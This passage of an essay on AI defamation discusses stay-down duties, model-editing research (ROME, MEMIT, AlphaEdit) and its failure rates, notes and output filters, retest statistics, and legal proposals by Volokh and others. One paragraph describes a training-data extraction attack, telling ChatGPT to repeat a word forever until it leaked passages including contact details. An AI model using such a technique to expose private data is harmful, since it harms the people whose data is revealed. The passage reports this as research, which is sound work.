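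The EU's Court of Justice has considered how far such a duty can extend. In 2019, in a case the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek brought against Facebook, it allowed national courts to order a host to remove posts equivalent to an illegal one, as long as the message was essentially unchanged and the host did not have to assess the differences itself. EU copyright law also requires large video and photo-sharing platforms to make their best efforts to keep reported works from being uploaded again. The Court upheld that duty in 2022, provided that the filters can adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. By that standard, OpenAI's block on every mention of Brian Hood would have been much too broad.

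The usual objection to stay-down rules is that they make websites monitor everything their users say. Section 512 doesn't make protection depend on monitoring, and the Digital Services Act forbids general monitoring duties. The objection is weaker for an AI developer, because it would be checking its own product's answers. It is stronger if the developer must keep people's private conversations to prove that the filter works, though testing the filter with its own prompts would remove most of that need.

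A stay-down duty for facts also needs a way to end, because a false statement can later become true, whereas a copyrighted film stays the same. A man whom a chatbot falsely called a convicted fraudster in 2026 could be convicted of fraud in 2028, and a filter that still blocked the statement would then be blocking accurate information. The developer would have to review old blocks and accept evidence that they were out of date.

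In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann treat notice and removal as one of several ways courts could apply copyright law to generative AI. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper and many co-authors distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's answers. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression, because a model retrained without a document may still produce something similar from what it learned elsewhere, as ChatGPT probably did in its false output about Holmen.

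Suppressing an output doesn't guarantee that the underlying information is removed from the model either. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) includes an experiment on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to behave as a helpful assistant and which rarely repeated its training text in normal use. When researchers told it to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped and began to reproduce passages from its training text, including some people's contact details.

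If someone can trick a chatbot into revealing a phone number it was supposed to withhold, the privacy failure is serious because that person can use the number. Extracting a retracted accusation the same way does less harm, since the person who had to trick the chatbot has good reason to doubt the accusation and ordinary users will never see it. A stay-down duty for false outputs could therefore focus on how often the falsehood returns in response to ordinary questions, whether or not some trace of it remains in the model's weights.

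## Experiments in correcting one fact in a model

A duty to stop a model from repeating a falsehood is reasonable only if developers can do it without breaking much else. In an invented example, Clara Venn, the chief accountant of Halden Shipping, gave evidence at its directors' fraud trial, and a chatbot generates the false claim that she was convicted. Venn sends the developer court records showing that she was a witness. The developer has to correct the model's answers so that they identify her as a witness rather than a defendant, however people word the question, without changing its answers about anyone else.

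The most direct way to correct one fact in a model is to change its weights, which is called model editing. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and control what the model reads or what users see.

### Rewriting one association

Much of the research on model editing builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They began by looking for where a model retrieves a fact. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately.

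"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes an experiment that ran GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model processed the prompt normally and answered "Seattle". The second run added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually kept the model from answering correctly. The third run kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. If "Seattle" became more probable again, that state had carried the information.

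Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks in the middle layers contributed most of this effect.

ROME treats one weight matrix in such a block as a store of keys and values. When the model reads "Clara Venn", the block produces a key, which is a list of numbers that stands for her. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives a value, another list of numbers, which contains what the model has learned about her. Correcting the falsehood takes three steps:

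1. Find her key by running the model on her name after 50 short random passages and averaging the results.
2. Search for a new value that makes the model continue "At the Halden trial, Clara Venn was the" with "witness". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Clara Venn is a", to preserve what else it knows about her.
3. Change the matrix so that her key returns the new value.

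The last step uses this formula:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k\* is Venn's key and v\* is the new value.
- C summarises the keys that the matrix usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the gap between the new value and the current one, scaled to the right size.

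Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the edit always stores the new association, but it also affects other keys. In the simplest case, where C has no effect and every key has length 1, 60% of the correction also applies to a colleague whose key overlaps with Venn's by 0.6. In the full formula, C reduces this problem by steering the change away from directions that common keys use.

An edit also needs a replacement for the falsehood. For Venn, that could be Venn's actual role at the trial. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT called a murderer, had no such role, so a developer would have to teach the model something like "no criminal record" or "I don't know". Most editing experiments insert a name or a short phrase, so they show little about how well a model learns either of those answers.

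### How well ROME worked

Meng and colleagues tested the editing method ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL, which are harder to insert than true ones because the model initially assigns them a low probability. After an edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases on the edited prompt and 96.4% on reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the right answer was still the more probable one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary further training on the new fact also scored 100% on the edited prompt, but cut the score for similar subjects to 40.4%.

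In these figures, an edit counts as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which is a weaker test than Venn needs. An edited model that gave "witness" a probability of 30% and "defendant" 20% would pass, although one answer in five would still defame her.

ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle." After a successful edit, someone who asks "Who was convicted at the Halden trial?" may therefore still get Venn's name, and the developer would need a separate edit for that question.

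Even a successful edit can produce new falsehoods. When Meng and colleagues edited a model to say that the physicist Pierre Curie's field was medicine, it generated details to suit his new profession, including that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. A model edited to say that Venn was a witness could similarly invent testimony for her, perhaps against a named colleague.

### Many corrections at once

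A large developer would have to correct many facts, and ROME handles one at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, calculates one change for a whole batch:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Here K₁ holds the keys of all the corrected subjects, R holds the differences between their new and current values, and C₀ represents the older associations that the change should disturb as little as possible. MEMIT then spreads the change over several layers so that no single matrix changes much. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it uses layers 3 to 8.

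MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, so some damage to the old ones is part of the calculation. AlphaEdit tries to rule that out. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, took the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, collected in a matrix K₀, and worked out which directions those keys don't use. A projection matrix P then restricts every edit to the unused directions, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

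and the sampled facts return the same values as before. If all the protected keys lay flat on a table, an edit could change how the matrix treats height without affecting any of them. In practice few directions are completely unused, so AlphaEdit also accepts those that the sampled keys use very little.

The table gives the main published scores, in per cent.

| Method and test | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Other facts, after editing | Other facts, before |
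|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, one edit, GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits at once, GPT-J | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 successive edits, Llama 3 8B | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 89.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 successive edits, Llama 3 8B | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 89.5 |

The GPT-J row shows results from a stricter test on randomly chosen facts, in which the correct answer must be the model's top choice. The other rows show results for facts about similar subjects, which an edit is more likely to disturb. AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT on successive edits, but the share of similar facts that the model got right still fell by more than 20 percentage points. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers the sampled Wikipedia facts, and few private people have a Wikipedia page.

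### Facts that follow from the correction

If Venn was only a witness, she served no sentence, so the claim that "Halden's former chief accountant went to prison" is also false. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested whether methods for editing a fact in a model also update the facts that follow from it. The leading methods often changed the edited fact but not the others. Giving the model the new fact in the prompt, without changing its weights, worked best.

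Later results on the same test are similar. *SUIT* (2025), a paper about a newer editing method, reports 100 single edits of facts about well-known subjects. After an AlphaEdit edit, the model correctly answered 48% of questions that required one further fact about the new answer. It got none right when the question described the edited subject instead of naming it, as in "Halden's former chief accountant". MEMIT and the new method also scored zero on those questions, which may mean that the sample contained few of them. But the weakness matters for defamation, because readers can identify someone from a description without seeing a name.

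Models that reason in writing before they answer may do better, because they can first identify the chief accountant and then retrieve the corrected fact about her. *EngramEdit* (2026) updates facts in a memory component inside the model. Models edited this way used the edited facts in chains of up to four steps more successfully than models edited with the methods it was compared with.

### Tests closer to real use

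In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing methods would score this well in normal use. They collected questions that three open models had answered wrongly, used six methods to insert the right answers one at a time, then let the edited models answer freely. On Llama 2, the edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. The best method succeeded 61% of the time and the worst 1%.

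The main reason was how earlier studies had tested their edits. Many gave the model the correct preceding words at each step, so one wrong word could not lead to another. They also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one. If the correct answer was "witness", a model that wrote "witness, and was later convicted of fraud" would pass because the test scored only the first word. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 finish its answers, ROME's score on one version of the test fell from 95% to 48%. The edited models often gave the right answer first and then repeated it endlessly or added something false.

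When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10%, and ROME's fell to 0.1%. Only one method, a form of further training, stayed as high as 40%, and it ruined most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers made 100 edits in five batches of 20, retested the early batches as they went, and found that later edits had undone many of the earlier ones. If a developer corrected a model this way, fixing a falsehood about one complainant could bring back a falsehood about another.

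### Thousands of edits and newer models

A developer that accepted 100 notices a week and edited the model for each would make 5,000 edits in about a year. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that successive edits first degrade a model gradually and can then suddenly disable it. Models edited with the MEMIT method withstood more edits before this happened than those edited with ROME.

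AlphaEdit postpones the damage from repeated edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated its experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and obtained almost the same scores after 2,000 edits. After 5,000, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one only 49% of the time, which is about chance. By 10,000 edits, its score on a broad test of knowledge had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it was worse at identifying which requests to refuse. The edited models also wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores were good. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

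In tests, AlphaEdit did well on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but failed on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma 2, which is in the model family that Senator Blackburn complained about. On one test, the edited Gemma 2 gave the new answer less than 1% of the time, probably because Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block, which distorts the edit.

Many newer models differ even more from the ones these methods were designed for. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading open models such as DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6 replace the single feed-forward block with many smaller "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. What the model has learned about Venn may therefore be spread over several experts, and a differently worded question may reach different ones. Maksimov and colleagues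 knew of only one earlier editing method built for such models. Their own method performs about as well as strong alternatives and runs up to six times faster.

The broadest recent comparison is unfavourable to weight editing. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested methods on open models with up to 14 billion weights and found that most of those that changed weights destroyed the model's reasoning after many successive edits. AlphaEdit largely preserved reasoning, but it disturbed answers to unrelated questions and often failed on implied facts. Ren and colleagues suggest a reason for such damage. A model's internal states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the states by c in direction k, the shift relative to the usual variation is

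$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c|}{\sigma_k}$$

where n is the number of texts sampled and σₖ measures how strongly the states vary in that direction. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, σ is 4,922 in the strongest direction and about 0.00004 in the weakest. The same small shift is therefore more than 100 million times larger, in relative terms, in the weakest direction. Ren and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since a weak direction might matter little to the answer. Larger relative shifts did go with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit.

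The best evidence on the other side comes from fine-tuning on the corrected facts. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that earlier studies had trained a model on each fact until it was learned before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. They instead trained on the whole set of facts several times, as in normal training. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the success rate of one existing method from 75–80% to almost 100%. Their own version, which changes only a small part of the model, handled 100,000 edits and worked on a model with 72 billion weights, in both cases without harming general abilities. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable results after up to 2 million edits, but only on smaller models.

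Ren and colleagues did not include either of these methods in their comparison, so the disagreement remains open. Fine-tuning in batches would suit developers well, since they could collect a week's accepted notices, add them to all the earlier ones and train on the whole set. None of these experiments used the much larger models behind ChatGPT or Gemini, whose weights outside researchers can't change. Their developers could run the same tests and publish the results.

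### Corrections that come undone

A correction can also fail when a model reasons before it answers. Ren and colleagues edited a small reasoning model from DeepSeek and found that it often produced the right next word, then returned to the outdated fact as it continued to reason. Sometimes it invented a plausible explanation to reconcile the two. In Venn's case, such a model might write that she was a witness, add that someone at Halden went to prison, and conclude that she must have been convicted later.

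A developer could try to remove the accusation instead of replacing it. This is called machine unlearning, and one common form trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable. Unlearning doesn't require a replacement fact, but the model may produce another false statement in place of the first. Facts that seem to have been removed can also reappear after further training, or when someone asks in another language or with an unusual prompt.

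Edits also don't automatically carry over to the next model. If the developer trains it from scratch on similar text, the falsehood may return for the same reasons. The developer therefore needs to keep a list of accepted corrections, include them in the training of each new model and test for them before release.

### Fixes outside the weights

Developers have three other tools for a specific falsehood, and each can take effect without retraining anything.

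If the falsehood comes from a web page, the developer can stop the system from fetching that page, often within minutes. This also blocks any true information on the page, and other sites may have copied the false claim. Persuading the website to correct the page takes longer but also helps people who read it directly.

The developer can also add a verified note to the model's input. When a question concerns Venn, the system looks up her entry in a list of corrections and places a sentence such as "Clara Venn gave evidence at the Halden trial as a witness" before the question. The note doesn't need to mention the accusation, so it won't introduce the falsehood to someone who asked about her accounting career.

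Correcting models with notes has worked well in experiments. Ren and colleagues compared the weight editors with a simple system that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. After many successive corrections to the DeepSeek reasoning model, accuracy with notes was 90% on both original and reworded questions. With AlphaEdit, one of the weight editors, it was 46% on original questions and 35% on reworded ones. On questions about implied facts, accuracy was 45% with notes and 8% with AlphaEdit. With notes, the model's answers to unrelated questions also stayed as good as before. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a model trained to consult a separate database could likewise reason with several hundred altered facts as soon as the database changed.

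A note fails if the system doesn't detect that a question is about Venn, for example because the user misspells her name. The system can also add the note to an answer about another Clara Venn. A 45% score on implied facts is still poor, so a note alone may not stop the model from writing that Halden's chief accountant went to prison.

A claim-level filter can catch some of what the note misses. It looks for one accusation about one person, unlike the block on Brian Hood's name. A program checks whether a draft answer refers to Venn, by name or by description. If it does, a second model checks whether any sentence states or implies that a court convicted her. If one does, the system rewrites the answer or generates a new one.

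Checking first whether an answer is about Venn greatly reduces mistakes. Suppose that a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and that the second model wrongly flags one in 100,000. If it checked every answer, it would block 1,000 harmless ones a day. If it checked only the 200 about Venn, it would block a harmless one about once every 500 days. The actual error rate on those 200 would be higher, because some would correctly say that she was never convicted. The filter also holds back each sentence until it has checked it, so users wait slightly longer.

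| Fix | Speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | Quick to compute, slower to test and release | Every product that runs the new weights | Damage to other facts and abilities |
| Excluding a source | Minutes | Answers that would have used that page | Loss of true information on the page |
| Adding a verified note | Minutes, once someone has checked the evidence | Questions that the system recognises as being about her | Slower answers and occasional confusion with a namesake |
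| Filtering the claim | Probably hours or days, including tests | All answers in that product, whatever the origin of the falsehood | Some true statements blocked, slightly slower answers |

For a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, the best order is probably to filter the claim at once, add a note as soon as someone has checked the court records, and include the correction in the next round of training. People who download an open-weight model don't get the filter or the notes, so its developer has to put the correction in the weights.

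Developers have said little about which of these tools they use. The known examples are OpenAI's name blocks and web searches, and the machine-learning revision that Google mentioned in Munich without giving details. No developer appears to have said publicly that it used ROME or a similar editor to answer a complaint about a person. The test results give developers good reasons to choose notes and filters over weight editing.

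### How many clean tests are enough

Whatever fix the developer chooses, it has to check that the falsehood has stopped. Suppose that it asks n independent questions about Venn and none of the answers repeats the accusation. If the true recurrence rate is r, the probability of that result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the tests haven't ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level:

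$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. After 300 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. If people ask about Venn 200 times a day, the model could then repeat the false claim twice a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean tests. At an assumed tenth of a cent per answer, those tests would cost $300, which is affordable for one serious accusation but not trivial for thousands of minor ones.

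If the false output recurs once in 300 tests, the upper limit on its rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The developer shouldn't then make a small change, run another 300 tests and report only the set in which it didn't recur.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real questions and are independent of one another. If the developer tries ten wordings 30 times each and all the answers are clean, it has still sampled only ten wordings. By the same formula, up to 26% of the wordings people use could trigger the accusation at least sometimes. Three hundred different questions, chosen to reflect how people ask, are much better evidence. Some should use descriptions such as "Halden's chief accountant", and some should start from the trial. The developer should also try questions designed to trigger the accusation, but report those results separately, because they don't measure how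 often ordinary users see it.

Another model will usually have to grade the answers, and it will make mistakes. If it misses one in ten repetitions of the falsehood, finding none in 300 tests gives an upper limit of about 1.1% on the repetition rate. It must read each answer to the end, since edited models often add the falsehood after a correct start. It should also count refusals and errors about other people, or a fix that stops the model from discussing Venn at all would get a perfect score.

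The result applies only to the system the developer tested. A new model, a different search index or a modified filter can change the rate, so the developer should repeat the tests after each major update.

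## Proposals for a duty to act after notice

The best-known proposal for a duty to act after notice comes from the law professor Eugene Volokh. His 2023 paper *Large Libel Models?* argues that a company may meet the actual malice standard if it has been told about a particular fabricated statement and does nothing. In practice, companies would need a system for receiving notices and an output filter to block the reported statements.

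### Volokh's notice and blocking

Volokh's example is a public figure he calls R.R. In March 2023, ChatGPT told Volokh that R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and it invented a Reuters quotation as evidence, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Can AI be sued for defamation?* (2024). In a draft of his article, serialised on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh imagines R.R. complaining that the quotations don't appear in the publications the program cites and that no record of a federal prosecution exists. An employee can check both points with a few searches.

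After receiving notice of a false accusation, the company adds it to a table of statements its system may not output, and a program checks each answer against the table before the user sees it. The company has to write the program only once, and it adds a row for each later notice. If the company doesn't act "fairly promptly" after notice, it is knowingly or recklessly publishing a falsehood.

Volokh concedes that the filter would block some harmless answers and miss some reworded accusations, so he asks only for reasonable steps. He would require a company that says filtering is impossible to prove it. He suspects that software able to score near the 90th percentile on the bar exam can also be stopped from linking one name to an embezzlement conviction. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, and it is more likely to be right now that a second model can check an answer for a particular accusation.

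The proposed duty doesn't extend to facts in real dispute. If a chatbot accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the subject denies it, Volokh is inclined to think that the company shouldn't have to investigate. Cases where a chatbot confuses two people fall between that case and R.R.'s, because the sources exist but describe someone else. His reasoning for the duty seems to apply to them too, since an employee who reads the cited page can usually see the mistake.

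RonNell Andersen Jones, a law professor at the University of Utah, told Columbia Journalism Review that the fault rules in defamation law assume a human speaker with a human state of mind. A notice partly solves this problem by giving at least one employee the relevant knowledge. The plaintiff may still have to connect that knowledge to the people responsible for the output, as the Delaware ruling in Robert Starbuck's case showed.

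Volokh also thinks reasonable blocking should be enough to avoid liability for knowing defamation. Under this theory, a company that blocked the accusation against R.R. would not have to correct it publicly or contact anyone who had already read it.

### Negligence in the design

Volokh's second theory doesn't depend on notice. Private plaintiffs usually have to prove only negligence, and he would have courts treat a chatbot somewhat like a car with a dangerous design. Courts would ask whether the company failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as checking that a quotation exists in the training data.

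The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests other precautions. If checking quotations proves infeasible, the program could stop using quotation marks, which lead readers to believe the words are real. It could also recheck its own answers. When Volokh asked GPT-4 for law professors with criminal convictions, it named a professor and said that person had faced allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more detail, it replied that there had been no such allegations. Most users would never ask the second question, so Volokh suggests that the program do this check itself, at least when an answer seems to accuse someone of misconduct.

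Volokh adds that a company should at least have considered the risk of libel. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech, self-harm and illegal goods, but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. He cites a California decision that allowed a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury as evidence of a design defect.

A design-defect theory could make a company liable for the first false output, unlike a duty that begins with notice. But it requires much more of the plaintiff, who must show that a better design existed and would have prevented the harm. Mark Walters offered no such evidence against OpenAI. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that courts have not yet adopted a general theory of duty or defect for AI.

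Dickinson combines the two theories and argues that neither needs a new statute. In his view, a developer is liable if a defective design caused the libel. If no better design was available when it built the model, it is still liable if it learns of the libel, has a chance to correct it, and keeps publishing it. He points out that companies have long been liable for libels that nobody meant to write. In 1983, for example, a Georgia court considered a telephone directory that had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

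Dickinson distrusts laws written for a single technology. Early elevator laws in many American states banned anyone under 18 from operating an elevator travelling faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles per hour. A law that required output filters could become just as outdated. That risk is a good reason to define a duty by its result, such as how rarely the falsehood recurs, and let companies choose the method. It is a weaker reason to have no statute, because complainants need to know, before anyone goes to court, what to send and how long to wait.

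### Goldberg's reply

John Goldberg, a tort scholar at Harvard, found most of Volokh's analysis persuasive when he reviewed it for JOTWELL, a site where law professors review recent scholarship. But he thinks companies face less liability than Volokh supposes. In his view, a private person has a strong claim if she can prove that an employer rejected her after reading a chatbot's false accusation. Another private person might hear from a friend that a certain question produces a libel about him, without knowing whether anyone else has seen it. Even if he proves fault, he will struggle to prove that the answer caused him any loss.

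The law may be getting less favourable to the second person. Courts have traditionally let juries presume that some libels caused harm, but a 2023 draft of a new Restatement proposed giving plaintiffs in those cases only nominal damages. Goldberg adds that even if a prominent disclaimer doesn't defeat a claim, it may make judges doubt that the answer caused any loss.

Events have largely supported him. Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm, and Brian Hood gave up his claim partly because of the cost. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, most of the American suits ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement. Wolf River Electric is unusual because its customers explained why they had cancelled. If most complainants can't prove a loss, a company can ignore most notices without paying anything. A court order to stop, like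 the one in Munich, would help those complainants more than a right to damages.

Goldberg also expects Congress to intervene. In 1995, he writes, a hint of liability was enough for the technology industry to obtain Section 230, and AI companies might win similar protection after losing a few court cases. He thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much, which is Volokh's concern.

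### The James Madison Institute's five conditions

A Florida think tank has proposed giving AI companies much of the protection that Goldberg feared. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), by Spence Purnell, starts from the premise that Section 230 generally covers chatbots because they rework other people's text. A provider would lose the immunity only if all of these conditions held:

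1. The model made a concrete factual allegation that nobody can reasonably trace to a source.
2. The user neither asked for the accusation nor supplied it in the prompt.
3. The provider received a notice that gave the exact prompt and output, explained why the claim was false and defamatory, and included enough context to verify this.
4. The complainant suffered actual harm to reputation or finances.
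5. The provider failed to remove, correct or otherwise mitigate the falsehood within a reasonable time, given its scale and what was technically feasible.

Purnell draws much of this from Volokh, but Volokh rejects the premise. Reason quotes him as saying that immunity for an AI's libels would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". In the same article, Jess Miers, a law professor at Akron, argues that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, so the developers at least partly create the text. Purnell presents his conditions as a way to hold providers responsible, but they would probably leave providers with less liability than they face now.

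The fourth condition would exclude Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because he named nobody else in his complaint who had read the false claim that he murdered his sons. A company could verify that he was innocent, leave the claim in place and keep its immunity. The first condition might exclude Ashley MacIsaac, since Google could trace the convictions to another man's real record. The second condition is the most useful part of the proposal because it distinguishes a user who asks what is known about a doctor from one who tells the model to invent a scandal about her.

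Purnell offers the conditions only as a possibility. He leaves open how a provider should verify a complainant's identity, what it should tell the complainant, and whether it should delete the answer, add a correction or repair the model. He also warns against heavy rules for a problem that may be shrinking as models improve.

*LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI applications, argues that companies often deploy models without any defined way to get false outputs corrected. It accepts that error rates are falling but argues that some false outputs are inherent in how models work. A lower average error rate doesn't give people whom a model still misdescribes a way to get the error corrected.

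### Bills in New York and New Jersey

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (S5668, 2025) would set a deadline for corrections. It covers chatbots that stand in for a human representative or otherwise act for a company. The company could not disclaim liability when wrong information costs a user money or causes other demonstrable harm. It would escape liability if, within 30 days of notice, it corrected the information and "substantially or completely" cured the harm. If an airline's chatbot promised a refund that the airline doesn't offer, and a traveller bought a ticket because of it, the airline would have to correct the chatbot and compensate the traveller to escape liability. Neither Volokh nor Purnell asks for compensation as well as correction.

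However, this part of the bill protects a chatbot's users, not the people the chatbot describes. The organisers who read the false summary about MacIsaac might have a claim for their own losses, but MacIsaac would not. The bill also excludes developers that license their technology to others, so the duty would fall on the airline, which can filter answers but may be unable to retrain the model. An earlier Assembly version, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), exempted companies with 20 or fewer employees, but the Senate text does not. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) lists the bill's last recorded stage as a Senate committee on 7 January 2026.

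Liability under New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would not depend on notice. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers responsible for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which helped write the model for the bill, listed reputational injuries among the harms chatbots cause. But the duty again protects users, so it fits Holmen's case better than MacIsaac's, because Holmen read the false story himself. The bill would also generally bar companies from keeping chat logs for more than two years, which would make it impossible to trace some of the people an old answer had misled. As of 17 November 2026, the bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

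### Objections and replies

Volokh thinks the best argument for immunity may be that an AI answer is only a first step in research. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, he compares the answer with a report to the police. The law protects someone who reports a neighbour on a mistaken suspicion, because the police will investigate before they act. Similarly, a chatbot could offer a lead for the user to check.

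He replies that many users won't check. He imagines a search that falsely says a court found Dr Jane Schmane guilty of malpractice. A patient who can choose another doctor has little reason to investigate, and enough such decisions could ruin her practice. Legal protection for tentative accusations also usually comes with safeguards, such as punishment for liars or a hearing at which the accused can answer, and chatbots have none. The objection is weaker still after a notice, since the company can then check the claim before repeating it.

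Companies can also say that they warn users about errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* argues that a user who accepts a chatbot's terms can give up his own rights but not Schmane's. A newspaper that called a man a child molester could not protect itself by adding that the report might be inaccurate. Under the Restatement, someone who repeats a libel can be liable even if he says he doesn't believe it. Readers may know that AI is no more reliable than gossip, but Volokh, quoted on the UK Human Rights Blog, says gossip can still be "quite damaging". The court in *Walters* gave warnings more weight, though the reader there also had specific reasons to doubt the answer.

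The cost of judging claims is a more serious problem. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* accepts that companies would pay large legal bills even when they won, that juries might wrongly decide a safer design was feasible, and that insurers might refuse to cover the risk. Companies could respond by limiting what their chatbots say about real people. Google's Gemini already declined to answer questions about elections and candidates in early 2024, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

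Volokh answers that manufacturers in other industries face the same costs, and that the people a new product injures shouldn't have to pay for innovation. He still calls negligence liability for AI libels "a hard call". A duty limited to reported falsehoods would cost much less, because an employee could often resolve a complaint by looking for the article or court record the output cites.

Some complaints would still need a lawyer. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* describes cases Grybniak had recently brought against Google and X over answers that allegedly continued after he complained. One answer attributed an accusation to both a federal court and the SEC, the US financial regulator. The attribution to the SEC seems to be true and the one to the court false, because the legal provisions involved don't require fraudulent intent. An employee with 20 minutes could easily get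 that wrong. The company could avoid most of the difficulty by quoting the court's finding.

Powerful people could use notices to suppress true statements. The James Madison Institute warns that making companies easily liable would encourage them to censor too much, and the flawed copyright notices of 2013 suggest that many complaints would be doubtful. Volokh's exception for credible sources partly addresses this concern. If a minister denies a newspaper's report that he took a bribe, the chatbot can keep attributing the allegation to the newspaper. The exception wouldn't protect a true statement whose source has disappeared from the web, such as a statement about a builder's fraud conviction that came from an old report. Neither proposal contains a penalty for lying in a notice. A sensible rule would add one and require a record of accepted complaints, so that an independent reviewer could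 look for true statements that the company had blocked.

Small developers might be unable to comply. Volokh notes that OpenAI, which already had over $10 billion in funding in 2023, could afford lawyers and insurance that new rivals could not. But a company with a hundredth of the users should receive roughly a hundredth of the complaints, so checking them would cost much less. The cost of building a filter doesn't shrink in the same way, though a shared tool or a longer deadline could help. An exemption based on the number of employees would be a poor solution, because a firm with 15 staff can have millions of users.

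### How the designs compare

The table compares Volokh's proposal, the James Madison Institute's conditions, Dickinson's account of existing law and the main correction rule in New York's S5668.

| | Notice and blocking (Volokh) | Five conditions (James Madison Institute) | Existing law (Dickinson) | New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a notice | The falsehood and evidence that the company can check | The exact prompt and output, and why the claim is false and defamatory | Anything that makes the developer aware of the libel | Notice of the harm, with no set form |
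| Who decides the truth | The company, through basic checks, then a court | The company, then a court | A court | A court, if the two sides disagree |
| Deadline | "Fairly promptly" | A reasonable time | None, beyond an opportunity to correct | 30 days |
| Required action | Take reasonable steps to block the falsehood | Remove, correct or otherwise mitigate it | Correct it or stop publishing it | Correct it and cure the harm |
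| Retesting | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Reply to the complainant | Not specified | Left as an open question | Not specified | Not specified |
| Appeal | Only by suing | Only by suing | Only by suing | Only by suing |
| Penalty | Damages for defamation | Loss of immunity, then damages | Damages for defamation | Liability for the user's loss |

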